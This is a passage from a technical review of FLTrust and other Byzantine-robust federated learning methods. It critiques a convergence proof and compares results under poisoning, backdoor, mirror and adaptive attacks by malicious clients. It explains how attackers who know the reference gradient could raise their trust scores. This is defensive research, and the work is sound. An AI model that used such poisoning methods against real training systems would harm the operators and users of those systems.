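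The square root in the formula is valid only for $\alpha = \mu/(2L^2)$, and a smaller step also makes less progress. The problem is easy to miss because the theorem is stated with $\alpha$ free, so a very small $\alpha$ seems to make $1-\rho$ less than 1.

No other step size repairs the proof. For a loss with curvature between $\mu$ and $L$, an exact gradient step may only multiply the model's distance to $w^*$ by $1-\alpha\mu$ in the flattest direction, so no general bound can have a smaller factor. Adding $2\alpha L$ gives at least $1 - \alpha\mu + 2\alpha L$, which is at least $1+\alpha L$ and therefore above 1 for any step size.

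The cause is the third inequality. It allows an error twice as long as the true gradient, and so it allows $g = -\nabla F(w)$, a step in exactly the wrong direction. FLTrust rules this out when $g_0$ is accurate, but the proof doesn't use this fact. Since $g$ is no longer than $g_0$ and less than 90° away from it, the distance between them is below $\sqrt2\,\|g_0\|$, whereas the proof uses $2\,\|g_0\|$. The sharper constant isn't enough either, because the factor is still at least $1 + (\sqrt2-1)\alpha L$.

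### A counterexample with only malicious clients

A faulty proof can still have a true conclusion. In this case the conclusion is false too, at least when all clients are malicious.

Take the loss $F(w) = \tfrac12\|w\|^2$ with two or more parameters. Its minimum is at zero, and $\mu = L = 1$, so the proof's step size is $\alpha = 0.5$. Suppose every example has this same loss. Then the reference update is exact, $g_0 = -w$, and points straight at the minimum. All clients are malicious and send the same vector, which has cosine similarity 0.1 with $g_0$. Their equally low scores cancel in the weighted average, so the server applies the malicious vector at the full length $\|w\|$. The new squared distance from the minimum is

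$$\|w + 0.5\,g\|^2 = \|w\|^2\,(1 - 0.1 + 0.25) = 1.15\,\|w\|^2$$

For example, the update (−0.1, 0.995) moves $w = (1, 0)$ to about (0.95, 0.50). This is slightly closer to zero along the first axis but much further from it along the second, so the overall distance from zero grows. Repeating the attack for 100 rounds increases that distance about a thousandfold.

One honest client in a hundred does not prevent this. Its update has a score of 1 and so gets about 9% of the weight, but the squared distance still grows by 3% per round. With two honest clients, the same attack fails and the squared distance shrinks by about 7% per round.

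Assuming a bounded region does not fix the theorem, because FLTrust has no step that keeps the model inside the region. If the server added one, it would limit the distance, but it would do so under any aggregation rule, including the plain average.

### What the rule does guarantee

The rule supports a weaker result, which Cao and colleagues do not state. Let $F_0$ be the loss on the reference dataset, with curvature at most $L_0$, and suppose that the server computes $g_0$ from the whole reference dataset in one step. (Cao and colleagues make the same assumption in their proof, although their algorithm samples a batch.) Let $M$ again be the movement of the combined update along $g_0$, as a fraction of the length of $g_0$. Then

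$$F_0(w + \alpha g) \le F_0(w) - \alpha\left(M - \frac{\alpha L_0}{2}\right)\|g_0\|^2$$

So the loss on the reference data falls in every round if $\alpha < 2M/L_0$. If some clients are honest, $M$ is at least the minimum calculated earlier from their average score and the malicious share. For an average honest score of 0.4 and 90% malicious clients, that minimum is 0.19, so any step size below $0.38/L_0$ is small enough. If all clients are malicious, there is no such minimum. In the counterexample, a step size of 0.1 would be small enough for a cosine of 0.1, but the attacker could switch to a cosine of 0.01.

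However, the updates reduce $F_0$ rather than the true loss $F$. If $F_0$ is strongly convex, they lead the model towards the minimum of $F_0$, which the server could reach by training on the reference data alone. The argument fails near that minimum, because honest updates point towards $w^*$ instead and their scores can fall to zero. The guarantee is therefore about as good as the reference data alone would give.

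That is compatible with the experiment in which FLTrust reached an error of 0.05 and training on the reference images alone reached 0.21. In a strongly convex problem, the reference loss has only one minimum, but a neural network has many parameter settings that fit 100 images, and the clients' updates can lead it to one that also works on other images.

### Accepting only gradients close to the reference

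Cao and Lai (2019), in *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, published a similar theorem before FLTrust appeared. (The two papers have different first authors named Cao.) Their server accepts a client's gradient $g_i$ only if

$$\|g_i - g_0\| \le \xi\,\|g_0\|$$

where $\xi$ is a fixed number. It then averages the accepted gradients together with its own, weighted by dataset size. For $g_0 = (2, 0)$ and $\xi = 0.25$, the server accepts only vectors within 0.5 of (2, 0). It would reject both honest clients in the earlier worked example for FLTrust.

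The filter gives a tighter version of the inequality that fails in the FLTrust proof:

$$\|g - \nabla F(w)\| \le (1+\xi)\,\|g_0 - \nabla F(w)\| + \xi\,\|\nabla F(w)\|$$

With $\xi = 2$, this is FLTrust's inequality, but here the server chooses $\xi$ and can make it small. The factor per round, $1-\rho_1$, falls below 1 only if $\xi < \mu/(2L)$ and the reference gradient is accurate enough. FLTrust's value of 2 is thus at least four times too large. When Cao and Lai's condition holds, the distance to $w^*$ shrinks to at most $4\alpha(1+\xi)\Delta_1/\rho_1$. This bound holds for any number of malicious clients because it does not depend on the share of honest ones.

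The bound again grows as $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, and Cao and Lai acknowledge that it is no tighter than the bound for the reference data alone. They explain that in the worst case, the clients are all malicious and their gradients all pass the test. Any guarantee that covers every possible number of malicious clients has the same limit, because if all clients are malicious, the reference dataset is the server's only real information. A better guarantee has to assume that some share of the clients is honest.

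Under Cao and Lai's rule, every accepted gradient lies within $\xi\|g_0\|$ of $g_0$, and so does the average. With $\xi < 1$ and a small enough step, the reference loss therefore falls in every round until $g_0$ is zero. If the reference loss is strongly convex, the model ends exactly where training on the reference data alone would end, even if all clients are honest, and the clients can change only the path it takes to get there. This holds if the server draws the reference dataset once and keeps it, as Cao and Lai describe in their text. In their algorithm listing, the server draws the dataset inside the loop, which would give it much more clean data over time.

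The filter can still speed up training. In one of Cao and Lai's tests, a linear regression with 20 parameters, 60 of 100 clients sent their gradients with the sign reversed. The filter took 140 rounds to bring the loss down to 1.9, while the reference data alone took 300. The filter also did better than the reference data alone when 90 clients reversed their gradients. The server had 1,000 reference examples, as many as each client. The theorem does not cover this test because the data had a ratio $\mu/L$ of 1/100, which would require $\xi$ below 0.005, and Cao and Lai used 0.267.

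Even 0.267 is strict by the standards of federated learning, because it admits only gradients within about 15° of $g_0$. The honest clients that Perifanis and Pavlidis measured typically had trust scores of about 0.4. A gradient with that score is about 66° from $g_0$ and would be rejected.

Cao and Lai give a second theorem for a server that knows that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. The server keeps the $n-f$ accepted gradients closest to its own reference gradient. The error bound improves as the honest clients' combined data grow, which would be a gain over using the reference data alone. However, the bound relies on the claim that a malicious gradient in the kept set is no further from the true gradient than the worst honest one. The filter does not ensure this, because it measures distance from the reference gradient.

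A model with one parameter shows the difference. Let the true gradient be 1.0 and the reference gradient 1.3. Two honest clients send 0.95 and 1.05, and two malicious clients each send 1.5. With $\xi = 0.3$, the server accepts all four but keeps only the two closest to 1.3, which are the malicious ones. Their error is 0.5, ten times that of either honest client. If all datasets are equally large, averaging these two with the reference gradient gives 1.43, which is further from the true gradient than the reference gradient alone.

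To be correct, the claimed bound needs an extra term equal to twice the error of the reference gradient. With a malicious majority, all the kept gradients may be malicious, so the corrected bound is again worse than the bound for using the reference data alone.

### Learning from mostly false data

To do better than the reference data alone, a rule has to get information from the honest clients without knowing who they are. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies a general form of this problem. A learner estimates a property of the true distribution, such as its mean, from many data points. An unknown fraction $\beta$ of the points is genuine, and an adversary chooses the rest. In federated learning, each client's update is one point, $\beta$ is the honest share $1-p$, and the mean is the true gradient.

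The symmetry argument against a single reliable answer also applies here, with more than two groups. If $\beta = 0.2$, the attacker can form four clusters that look just like the honest one. In list-decodable learning, the learner instead returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. The list needs about $1/\beta$ entries, one for each cluster that could be honest.

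In semi-verified learning, the learner also receives a few points verified to come from the true distribution, which it can use to choose from the list. A few are enough because they only have to distinguish between a handful of candidates, not determine $d$ parameters. The probability that a wrong candidate fits better than the right one falls exponentially with the number of verified points, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

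Zhao and Wan (2023) summarise the error rates in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*. If the honest points have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the algorithm of Charikar and colleagues produces a list in which at least one candidate has an error on the order of $\sigma\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/\beta}$ or less, measured from the true mean. Later algorithms reduce this error to the order of $\sigma/\sqrt{\beta}$. Neither rate depends on the dimension, provided there are enough points.

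The mean of $N_A$ verified points alone has an error of up to $\sigma\sqrt{d/N_A}$. Ignoring constant factors, a learner that only picks from the list therefore benefits from the untrusted data only when $N_A$ is below $\beta d$. With $d = 10{,}000$ parameters and an honest share of $\beta = 20\%$, the threshold is 2,000 verified points.

More verified points do not make this method more accurate, because the learner cannot do better than the best candidate on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) identifies this as the weakness of the earlier algorithms, whose inaccurate lists lead to inaccurate semi-verified learners. It also notes that an earlier paper posed the best achievable rate for semi-verified learning as an open question. *A Data Prism* (2017) focuses on the case where the genuine fraction is small.

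### Using the reference data only where clients disagree

Zhao and Wan combine the clients' gradients with the reference gradient directly, without the list. They use the reference gradient in the few directions where the clients disagree strongly, and the clients' gradients in the rest.

In each round, the server computes the mean and covariance matrix of all the clients' gradients and uses the matrix to find the $k$ directions in which the gradients vary most. If the variance in the $k$-th direction is above a threshold $\lambda$, the server scores each gradient by its distance from the mean in these $k$ directions, relative to the overall variance there. It then removes gradients at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, and repeats the calculation on the remaining gradients. When the variance in the $k$-th direction has fallen below $\lambda$, the server stops and takes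 the part of its estimate in the top $k$ directions from the reference gradient and everything else from the mean of the remaining clients' gradients.

Suppose 30 of 100 clients are honest and send gradients close to (1, 1, 1), while 70 malicious ones send (1, 1, −9). The reference gradient, computed from few examples, is (0.6, 1.5, 1.2). The clients agree on the first two parameters and disagree widely on the third. With $k = 1$, the server takes 1 and 1 from the clients and 1.2 from the reference. The error is 0.2, compared with 0.67 for the reference gradient alone and 7 for the plain average.

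Few directions are enough because the attacker can form only about $1/\beta$ clusters as large as the honest one, and these clusters can differ from one another in only about $1/\beta$ directions. The theory requires $k > 8/\beta$, which means at least 41 directions for an honest share of 20%. An attacker can still shift the mean a little in all the other directions without raising the variance above the threshold, which leaves an error that reference data in $k$ directions cannot remove.

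For strongly convex losses, Zhao and Wan state a final distance from $w^*$ of the order of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\beta}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_A}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

up to logarithms. $N_A$ is the number of reference examples, $m$ is the number of examples per client, and $\sigma$ is the spread of single-example gradients. This assumes that the attacker controls a random selection of clients. If the attacker can look at all the honest gradients first and then choose which clients to corrupt, $m$ becomes $\beta m$.

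The reference data alone give a rate of $\sqrt{d/N_A}$. Zhao and Wan find the same rate for Cao and Lai's filter, for Zeno and for ByGARS, another method that uses clean data. Their own method's rate has $1/\sqrt\beta$ in place of $\sqrt d$. This factor is 2.2 for an honest share of 20% and 10 for a share of 1%, so the improvement would be large for a model with thousands of parameters.

But the rate holds only if the number of clients is at least of the order of $d/\beta$. For 12,810 parameters and an honest share of 20%, that means about 64,000 clients. Zhao and Wan acknowledge that their approach has a drawback when there are many more parameters than clients. Their experiment on handwritten digits is such a case, with 500 clients, 350 of them malicious, 50 reference images and a network with about 25,000 parameters. With these numbers, their bound on the squared gradient error is more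 than $2{,}200\,\sigma^2$, whereas the bound for the 50 reference images alone is about $510\,\sigma^2$. The method nevertheless did clearly better than Zeno, the filter and the reference data alone. The theory does not explain this result. The attack may have been easy to defend against, as the malicious clients sent only random noise in the regression tests, at least.

### How close these rates are to the best possible

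Zhao and Wan also prove a lower bound for estimating a mean. In the worst case, every method has, with a probability of nearly one half, an error of at least $\sigma/\sqrt{2\beta}$ if the attacker corrupts points at random, and at least $\sigma/(\sqrt2\,\beta)$ if the attacker chooses them after seeing the data. These bounds match their upper bounds apart from constants, and they call their method optimal.

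The lower bound applies only if

$$N_A \le \frac{\ln(d/4)}{2\beta\,\bigl(\ln(2/\beta)+1\bigr)}$$

With 10,000 parameters and an honest share of 20%, this allows at most five reference examples. A billion parameters raise the limit only to 14. The experiments use 50 or 100 examples, and for those numbers the result does not rule out a better method. A better method certainly exists when there is enough reference data, because the error of the reference mean falls towards zero as $N_A$ grows.

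These results require that the attacker does not know the reference data. Zhao and Wan show why with a mirror attack. Suppose the honest gradients lie around 1.0 and the reference gradient is 1.2. An attacker who knows this can place an equally large cluster around 1.4. The two clusters are then equally far from the reference, so the server cannot distinguish the honest one, and the clients' gradients give it no information beyond what it already had. Publishing the reference dataset, as the serverless version of FLTrust does, makes this attack possible.

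Zhao and Wan's proof assumes that the reference data are independent of the current model and of the malicious gradients. This is true in the first round. After that, the model depends on the reference data, because the server used the reference gradient to compute it. The server also sends each new model to every client, so malicious clients can compare it with the previous one, which makes the reference data harder to keep secret than the proof assumes. Chen and colleagues and Cao and Lai handle the dependence on the model by proving a bound for all models at once, which introduces their factor of $\sqrt d$. Zhao and Wan avoid this factor by leaving the dependence out, so the gap in their proof affects their main improvement.

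Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), including Zhao, present the same approach under the same title, *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*. They also claim to remove the factor $\sqrt d$ and reach the optimal rate.

The server could restore independence by using new reference examples in every round. With $T$ rounds, each round would have only $N_A/T$ examples, so the reference part of the error would grow by a factor of $\sqrt T$. The 50 images in the digit experiment would last for at most 50 rounds, at one image per round.

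## Tests with a rising malicious share

The proofs guarantee little beyond what the reference data alone would achieve, so the evidence that FLTrust works against a malicious majority comes from experiments. Cao and colleagues report that FLTrust keeps its accuracy on one dataset of handwritten digits with up to 90% malicious clients. In their comparison across six datasets, it tolerates much lower malicious shares, some below half. Most later studies test no more than 30% or 50% malicious clients, and their results differ on how much harm even a small minority can do.

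### Six datasets with 20% malicious clients

The six datasets include MNIST-0.5, the skewed digit images used in the tests above, and MNIST-0.1, which spreads the same images evenly among the clients. Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey images of clothing, CIFAR-10 of small colour photographs, and CH-MNIST of microscope images of colorectal cancer tissue. Human Activity Recognition (HAR) holds motion-sensor data from the phones of 30 people, and the model must recognise which of six activities, such as sitting or walking upstairs, a person is doing. Each person in HAR is one client, whereas Cao and colleagues divided the other datasets artificially, among 40 clients for CH-MNIST and 100 for the rest.

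Every client takes part in every round and runs one training step per round, for 1,000 to 2,500 rounds. By default, 20% of the clients are malicious and the server holds 100 reference examples, drawn at random from the same pool as the clients' data. This sampling favours FLTrust, since a real operator may not be able to collect such a representative sample. On CH-MNIST, the server has as many examples as an average client. Krum and the trimmed mean also have an advantage because they receive the exact number of malicious clients from the server.

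The table gives each rule's highest error under four untargeted attacks: label flipping, the Krum attack, the Trim attack and the adaptive attack. The second column gives FedAvg's error without an attack.

| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | FedAvg | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.1 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| MNIST-0.5 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
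| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| HAR | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

FLTrust's error stays within 0.04 of unattacked FedAvg's on every dataset, while each of the other rules fails badly on at least one. The comparison is reasonably fair, because Krum, the trimmed mean and the median are each tested against an attack designed for them, and FLTrust is tested against the adaptive attack. FLTrust also loses little accuracy when nobody attacks, with an error of 0.18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.16 for FedAvg and 0.54 for Krum, which discards all but one of the 100 updates.

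FLTrust keeps the success rate of the Scaling attack's backdoor at or below 0.03 on all six datasets. Under FedAvg, the rate is 1.00 on MNIST-0.5, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under both the trimmed mean and the median, it is 0.96 on CIFAR-10. Part of FLTrust's advantage comes from its rescaling, which shortens the very long updates that the attack relies on.

Cao and colleagues also varied the number of clients from 50 to 400 on MNIST-0.5 while keeping 20% of them malicious. FLTrust's accuracy hardly changed, as expected, since the number of clients cancels out in the weight formula.

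### Raising the share to 95%

For MNIST-0.5, Cao and colleagues plotted the error under each attack as the malicious share rose from 0 to 95%. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, which compare clients with one another, all fail well below the malicious shares at which their guarantees end. Under the Krum attack, Krum's error reaches 0.90 with 10% malicious clients, and the errors of the median and the trimmed mean exceed 0.85 at 40%.

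Cao and colleagues report that FLTrust's error stays similar to that of unattacked FedAvg when up to 90% of clients are malicious, including under the adaptive attack. The Scaling attack's success rate stays close to zero up to 95%. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the error stays similar at 95%, so at least one of the untargeted attacks probably raises it there.

When 90% of clients are malicious, the ten honest ones have about 6,000 images between them. That is 60 times as many as the server has, and apparently enough for the model to learn to recognise digits. On a harder task, the model would lose accuracy at this share even if the server identified and removed every malicious client, because most of the honest data would be missing.

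A second plot covers all six datasets but only the adaptive attack. For each dataset, Cao and colleagues summarise the plot by giving the malicious share at which FLTrust's error is still similar to that of FedAvg without an attack.

| Dataset | Malicious share tolerated | Honest clients left at the stated share |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.1 | over 60% | 40 of 100 |
| MNIST-0.5 | over 40% | 60 of 100 |
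| Fashion-MNIST | up to 60% | 40 of 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | up to 60% | 40 of 100 |
| HAR | up to 40% | 18 of 30 |
| CH-MNIST | over 40% | 24 of 40 |

The two accounts of the adaptive attack on MNIST-0.5 are hard to reconcile, since one gives the limit as 90% and the other as "over 40%". The figures don't strictly contradict each other, but "over 40%" would be an odd way to describe 90%, especially next to "over 60%" for the same digits without the skew. The discrepancy may arise because Cao and colleagues never define "similar". If the error rises slowly with the malicious share, a loose standard could give 90% and a strict one a little over 40%.

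The paper's abstract gives a more cautious range of 40% to 60%, which is the range the comparison across datasets supports. The 90% figure applies to one dataset. The only exact error the paper gives for a malicious majority is 0.04, on MNIST-0.1 with 60% malicious clients, the same as FedAvg's error without an attack.

Among the datasets compared, FLTrust's stated tolerance for malicious clients clearly exceeds one half only on MNIST-0.1, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On HAR, the dataset with real users, it is below one half. FLTrust may still do better than the median there, but the result is not evidence that it can withstand a malicious majority. The tolerated share also differs between tasks, and they do not all fail at 50%. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which malicious clients gain influence gradually as their share grows.

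### How strong the adaptive attack was

The adaptive attacker in these tests knows FLTrust's formula, the reference update and every honest update, and few real attackers would know as much. But it may not have used this knowledge well, as there are signs that its search for updates that push the model backwards added little to the attack.

With 20% malicious clients, FLTrust's error is the same to two decimal places under the adaptive attack as under the Trim attack on all six datasets. The adaptive attack starts its search from the Trim attack's vectors, so either there is no stronger attack on FLTrust to find, or the search barely moves from its starting point.

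The second explanation is plausible because the search tries only 100 random changes per malicious client in each round, while the network for the digit images has more than 100,000 parameters. Cao and colleagues chose these settings so that the attack converges, and the search did far more harm than the Trim attack against the variant in which the server's own update joins the average. But its failure to find much more harmful updates against FLTrust doesn't show that none exist.

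The attacker also plans only one round at a time, so it cannot choose an update that does little damage now but prepares for more later. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks on FLTrust may exist and leave them to future work.

### Sketch recognition with up to 100% malicious clients

Perifanis and Pavlidis tested shares of malicious clients of 0, 10, 30, 50 and 100% in their sketch-recognition experiment with ten clients. The table shows the attack success rates, in per cent, after 50 rounds.

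| Malicious share | Label flipping, FedAvg | Label flipping, FLTrust | Backdoor, FedAvg | Backdoor, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 12.6 | 0.8 | 21.9 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 31.3 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 97.8 | 97.8 | 54.7 | 50.2 |

FLTrust kept the success rates of both attacks near zero until every client was malicious, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed when up to 50% of clients were malicious. But no client's trust score ever fell to zero, so the malicious updates always had some effect on the model.

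That effect was still growing when training stopped. With half of the clients malicious, the backdoor's success rate under FLTrust rose from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50. Under FedAvg it rose from 27.3% to 31.3% over the same rounds, a larger increase in percentage points but a smaller one relative to its starting level. Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that FLTrust substantially slows the backdoor but does not eliminate it. Fifty rounds is short compared with the 1,000 or more in the FLTrust experiments, and nobody knows where the success rate under FLTrust would level off.

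The results also include no tests between 50% and 100% malicious clients. With ten clients, the untested cases are six, seven, eight and nine malicious clients, the only malicious majorities that still include an honest client. If the scores stayed as they were in the 50% backdoor run, nine malicious clients would have 77% of the weight. The table is consistent with the backdoor starting to work at 60% or only at 100%.

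The label-flipping results show that a larger malicious share doesn't always make an attack stronger. In the 30% run, the three malicious clients held 64% of all the circles, the class that this attack relabels. The 50% run used a different selection of five malicious clients, which held only 21%. As a result, the 50% attack failed even under FedAvg, which has no defence. When clients have skewed data, the result of a test at a single share may depend more on which clients the attacker controls than on how many.

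Several features of this test favour the defence. The attackers do not adapt to FLTrust, and the reference images come from the same distribution as the test images. Most of the network is frozen, so the attacker cannot train that part to detect the trigger pattern. Each configuration ran only once.

In contrast to this slow rise, *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) reports that the error of a model protected by FLTrust rose from 3% to 89% on digit images when about one sixth of all clients were fake. According to the paper, FLTrust weakens the harm in each round, but the harm can still accumulate until the model is useless. Fang and Gong also helped to design FLTrust.

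### Attackers who do not know the defence

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) assume a much weaker attacker in *XFED*. Their malicious clients do not communicate with one another, see no other client's data or updates, and do not know which defence the server uses. The attack still defeats most of the defences they tested, with FLTrust the main exception.

In these tests, FLTrust had 100 reference examples with no class overrepresented, and 20% of the clients were malicious. The tests cover images, shopping records and phone-sensor data, with 30 to 50,000 clients. The stronger of the two attack variants lowered FLTrust's accuracy by about 2 to 9 percentage points, depending on the task. On digit images, FLTrust lost 7 points, while the median, the trimmed mean and MultiKrum lost 12 to 15. Two newer defences that filter out unusual updates, FLAME and SignGuard, lost about 80 points.

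FLTrust was not always the best defence against older attacks. One of these, Min-Max, lowered its accuracy by 12 points on a dataset of handwritten characters. Cao and colleagues found a gap of at most 4 points, but with different attacks, networks and numbers of rounds.

Differences of a few points mean little here. Mouri and colleagues repeated their attack on digits with nine values of a setting that they say hardly affects its strength. FLTrust's losses ranged from 1.8 to 7.5 points, with no trend across the values. The results for other defences also fluctuated, so the cause is probably random variation between runs. Attacks that caused FLTrust to lose 7 or 8 points therefore can't be ranked reliably. The gap of more than 70 points between FLTrust and FLAME is far too large to be random variation.

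Mouri and colleagues varied the malicious share from 1% to 30%, so they did not test a malicious majority. They found FLTrust the most consistent defence over this range and recommend it where the server can collect a small trusted dataset, though they note that its accuracy depends strongly on that dataset's class balance.

They also repeated the attack of Xie and colleagues and found that FLTrust lost at most 7 points, compared with 85 in the original tests on digits. One possible reason is that the repetition ran for only 275 rounds, while the original digit runs lasted more than 1,500, so harm had less time to accumulate. Mouri and colleagues say that the attack is very sensitive to its settings and works better with large numbers of clients. But FLTrust lost less than 4 points in their tests with 10,000 and 50,000 clients, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

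The two results are not equally important to someone choosing a defence. An attacker can pick the settings that work, so one reproducible successful attack matters more than several failed ones. An independent repetition under the original conditions is missing.

### Why a list of attacks cannot establish a limit

To say that a defence tolerates a certain malicious share is to make a claim about every possible attack. Let $E(a,q)$ be the model's error under attack $a$ at malicious share $q$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error the operator will accept. The true tolerance is then

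$$p^* = \max\{\,p : E(a,q) \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every attack } a \text{ and every } q \le p\,\}$$

An experiment tests only a few attacks, whereas $p^*$ is defined over every attack. The measured tolerance is therefore at least $p^*$, and testing another attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged. A measured tolerance of 90% means that $p^*$ is at most 90%, apart from random variation between runs. A lower bound on $p^*$ would require a proof.

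Testing a defence against only a few attacks can be misleading, as Krum's results show. On MNIST-0.5 with 20% malicious clients, Krum's error rises from 0.10 without an attack to 0.91 under the Krum attack. It stays at 0.10 under label flipping, the Trim attack and the adaptive attack, so someone who tested only those three would wrongly conclude that malicious clients have no effect on Krum.

FedAvg is an even clearer case, because a single malicious client can make its average equal any vector, so its true tolerance is zero. Yet on HAR, with six malicious clients out of 30, its error is 0.03 under the Krum attack and 0.04 under the adaptive attack. Cao and colleagues explain such results by noting that none of the attacks they tested was designed for FedAvg. However, an attack can defeat a rule it was not designed for. The median's highest error on MNIST-0.5, 0.90, came from the attack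 designed for FLTrust.

If the digit result of Xie and colleagues holds up, $p^*$ for FLTrust is below 17% in their setting. Their system differs from that of Cao and colleagues, with 1,200 honest clients of which only a tenth take part in each round, so the number does not transfer directly. But the difference from 90% is large enough to show that measured tolerance can depend strongly on the choice of attacks.

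Testing against a list of attacks can still rule out a defence, as it does for Krum on most of these datasets, and can show which of several defences resists the attacks that people already use. The tests support FLTrust on the second point, mainly for malicious shares up to 30%, the range in which the most researchers have tested it.

### Training on the reference data alone

Most of these experiments compare FLTrust with FedAvg, Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. That comparison is too easy once most clients are malicious, because the other rules have no guarantee when more than half of clients are malicious, and several already fail at 20%. For a server that expects a malicious majority, the realistic alternative to FLTrust is to ignore its clients and train only on its trusted data.

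If the server ignores the clients and trains only on its reference data, its error is the same at every malicious share, and on MNIST-0.5 it is 0.21. The clients are worth using as long as FLTrust's error is lower than this, which Cao and colleagues report is the case up to a malicious share of 90%. This comparison is more informative than the fact that FLTrust beats Krum at 90%. However, Cao and colleagues report the reference-only error only for MNIST-0.5, so their results don't show at what share the clients stop being useful on the other five datasets.

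Unattacked FedAvg is also a poor benchmark at high malicious shares, because it learns from the data of all 100 clients, whereas at 90% only ten are honest. A fairer target is the error of a model trained only on those ten clients' data, which is roughly what a server could reach if it knew which clients were honest. FLTrust's error should fall between this target and the reference-only error. The closer it is to the target, the more of the honest clients' contribution the defence preserves. This comparison would also separate the damage done by the attack from the loss of honest data.

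The earlier tests by Cao and Lai and by Zhao and Wan compared their methods with training on the reference data alone. Their methods did better with 60% to 90% of clients malicious. Perifanis and Pavlidis do not report this comparison, and neither do Mouri and colleagues.

In the sketch experiment, this baseline would probably have been hard to beat. The model's accuracy on the test images was 97.66% before federated training and 97.64% after 50 rounds of FedAvg with honest clients, so an operator who cared only about ordinary sketches could have left the model as it was. Perifanis and Pavlidis found a benefit on the clients' own, deliberately difficult training images, where accuracy rose from 90.3% to 91.5%.

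With all ten clients malicious, further training on only the 1,000 clean reference images would almost certainly have avoided the backdoor, because none of those images contains the trigger. FLTrust doesn't switch to this automatically as long as any client has a positive trust score.

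## How good the reference dataset must be

In most tests so far, the server's examples were a random sample from the same pool as the clients' data. A real operator must collect them separately and may get too few, the wrong mix of cases, or examples that an attacker has altered. Even a good sample of the whole task can differ from the data of individual clients. All of these problems turn the reference update $g_0$ away from the direction of honest updates. Honest clients then score lower, and malicious clients can receive more weight without changing what they send.

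### Size

Cao and colleagues varied the reference dataset on MNIST-0.5 from 50 to 500 images, with 20% malicious clients. They found 100 images sufficient against every attack they tried, and larger sets lowered the errors only slightly.

Part of the reason may be that the server, like the clients, computes $g_0$ from a batch of 32 images each round. In any single round, $g_0$ is therefore about as noisy with 500 images as with 100. The difference builds up over the run. In 2,000 rounds the server draws 64,000 images, so it uses each of 100 images about 640 times, and the peculiarities of those images recur instead of averaging out.

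A simplified calculation, which is not from the FLTrust paper, shows what noise does to the scores. Suppose that honest clients' data and the reference data have the same distribution. The gradient of a single example is the true gradient $\nabla F$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $d$ parameters. Averaging $m$ examples leaves noise with a squared length of about $d\sigma^2/m$. In a space with many dimensions this noise is almost at a right angle to the true gradient, so the cosine similarity between $g_0$ and the exact update is about

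$$r_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\nu/m}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{d\,\sigma^2}{\|\nabla F\|^2}$$

A client that averages $b$ examples has a factor $r_b$ of the same form, and its trust score is about $r_0 r_b$.

The noise in each parameter may be tiny, but its square adds up over all $d$ parameters. With $\nu = 100$, a reference update from 100 examples has $r_0 = 0.71$. If a model has ten times as many parameters, all equally noisy, and a true gradient of the same length, then $\nu = 1{,}000$ and $r_0$ drops to 0.30. The server would need 1,000 examples to get back to 0.71. Real networks probably need fewer examples than this scaling suggests, because their noise is concentrated in far fewer directions than they have parameters. The digit network in the FLTrust tests has more than 100,000 parameters and still worked with 100 images.

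If the attacker does not know $g_0$, noise in $g_0$ mostly slows training, because it lowers malicious and honest scores by the same factor $r_0$. An attacker who knows $g_0$ can exploit the noise by having its clients send an update that points partly along the noise, which raises the update's trust score, and partly opposite to the exact update.

Suppose that $\nu = 100$, honest clients average 32 examples each, and malicious updates have a backward component equal to 0.3 of their length. If the server computes $g_0$ from 100 examples, malicious clients score 0.46 and honest ones 0.35. With 500 examples, malicious clients score 0.12 and honest ones 0.45. The table gives the resulting movement in the direction of the exact update, as a fraction of the length of $g_0$.

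| Malicious share | 100 examples in $g_0$ | 500 examples in $g_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 80% | −0.17 | 0.09 |

With 20% malicious clients, the larger reference dataset increases progress by about half. At 80%, training moves backwards with the smaller dataset but forwards with the larger one. The exact numbers depend on the chosen $\nu$, and few attackers would know both $g_0$ and the exact update. Cao and colleagues report that 100 images were enough on MNIST-0.5 with up to 90% malicious clients, even though their adaptive attacker knew $g_0$. They compared different sizes only at 20%, so it is unclear how much a larger reference dataset would help against a malicious majority.

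### Match to the task

Reference data that an operator collects by hand reflects the people who produce it. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, whose employees type on its keyboard to create reference data for next-word prediction. These employees probably don't write like the average Android user.

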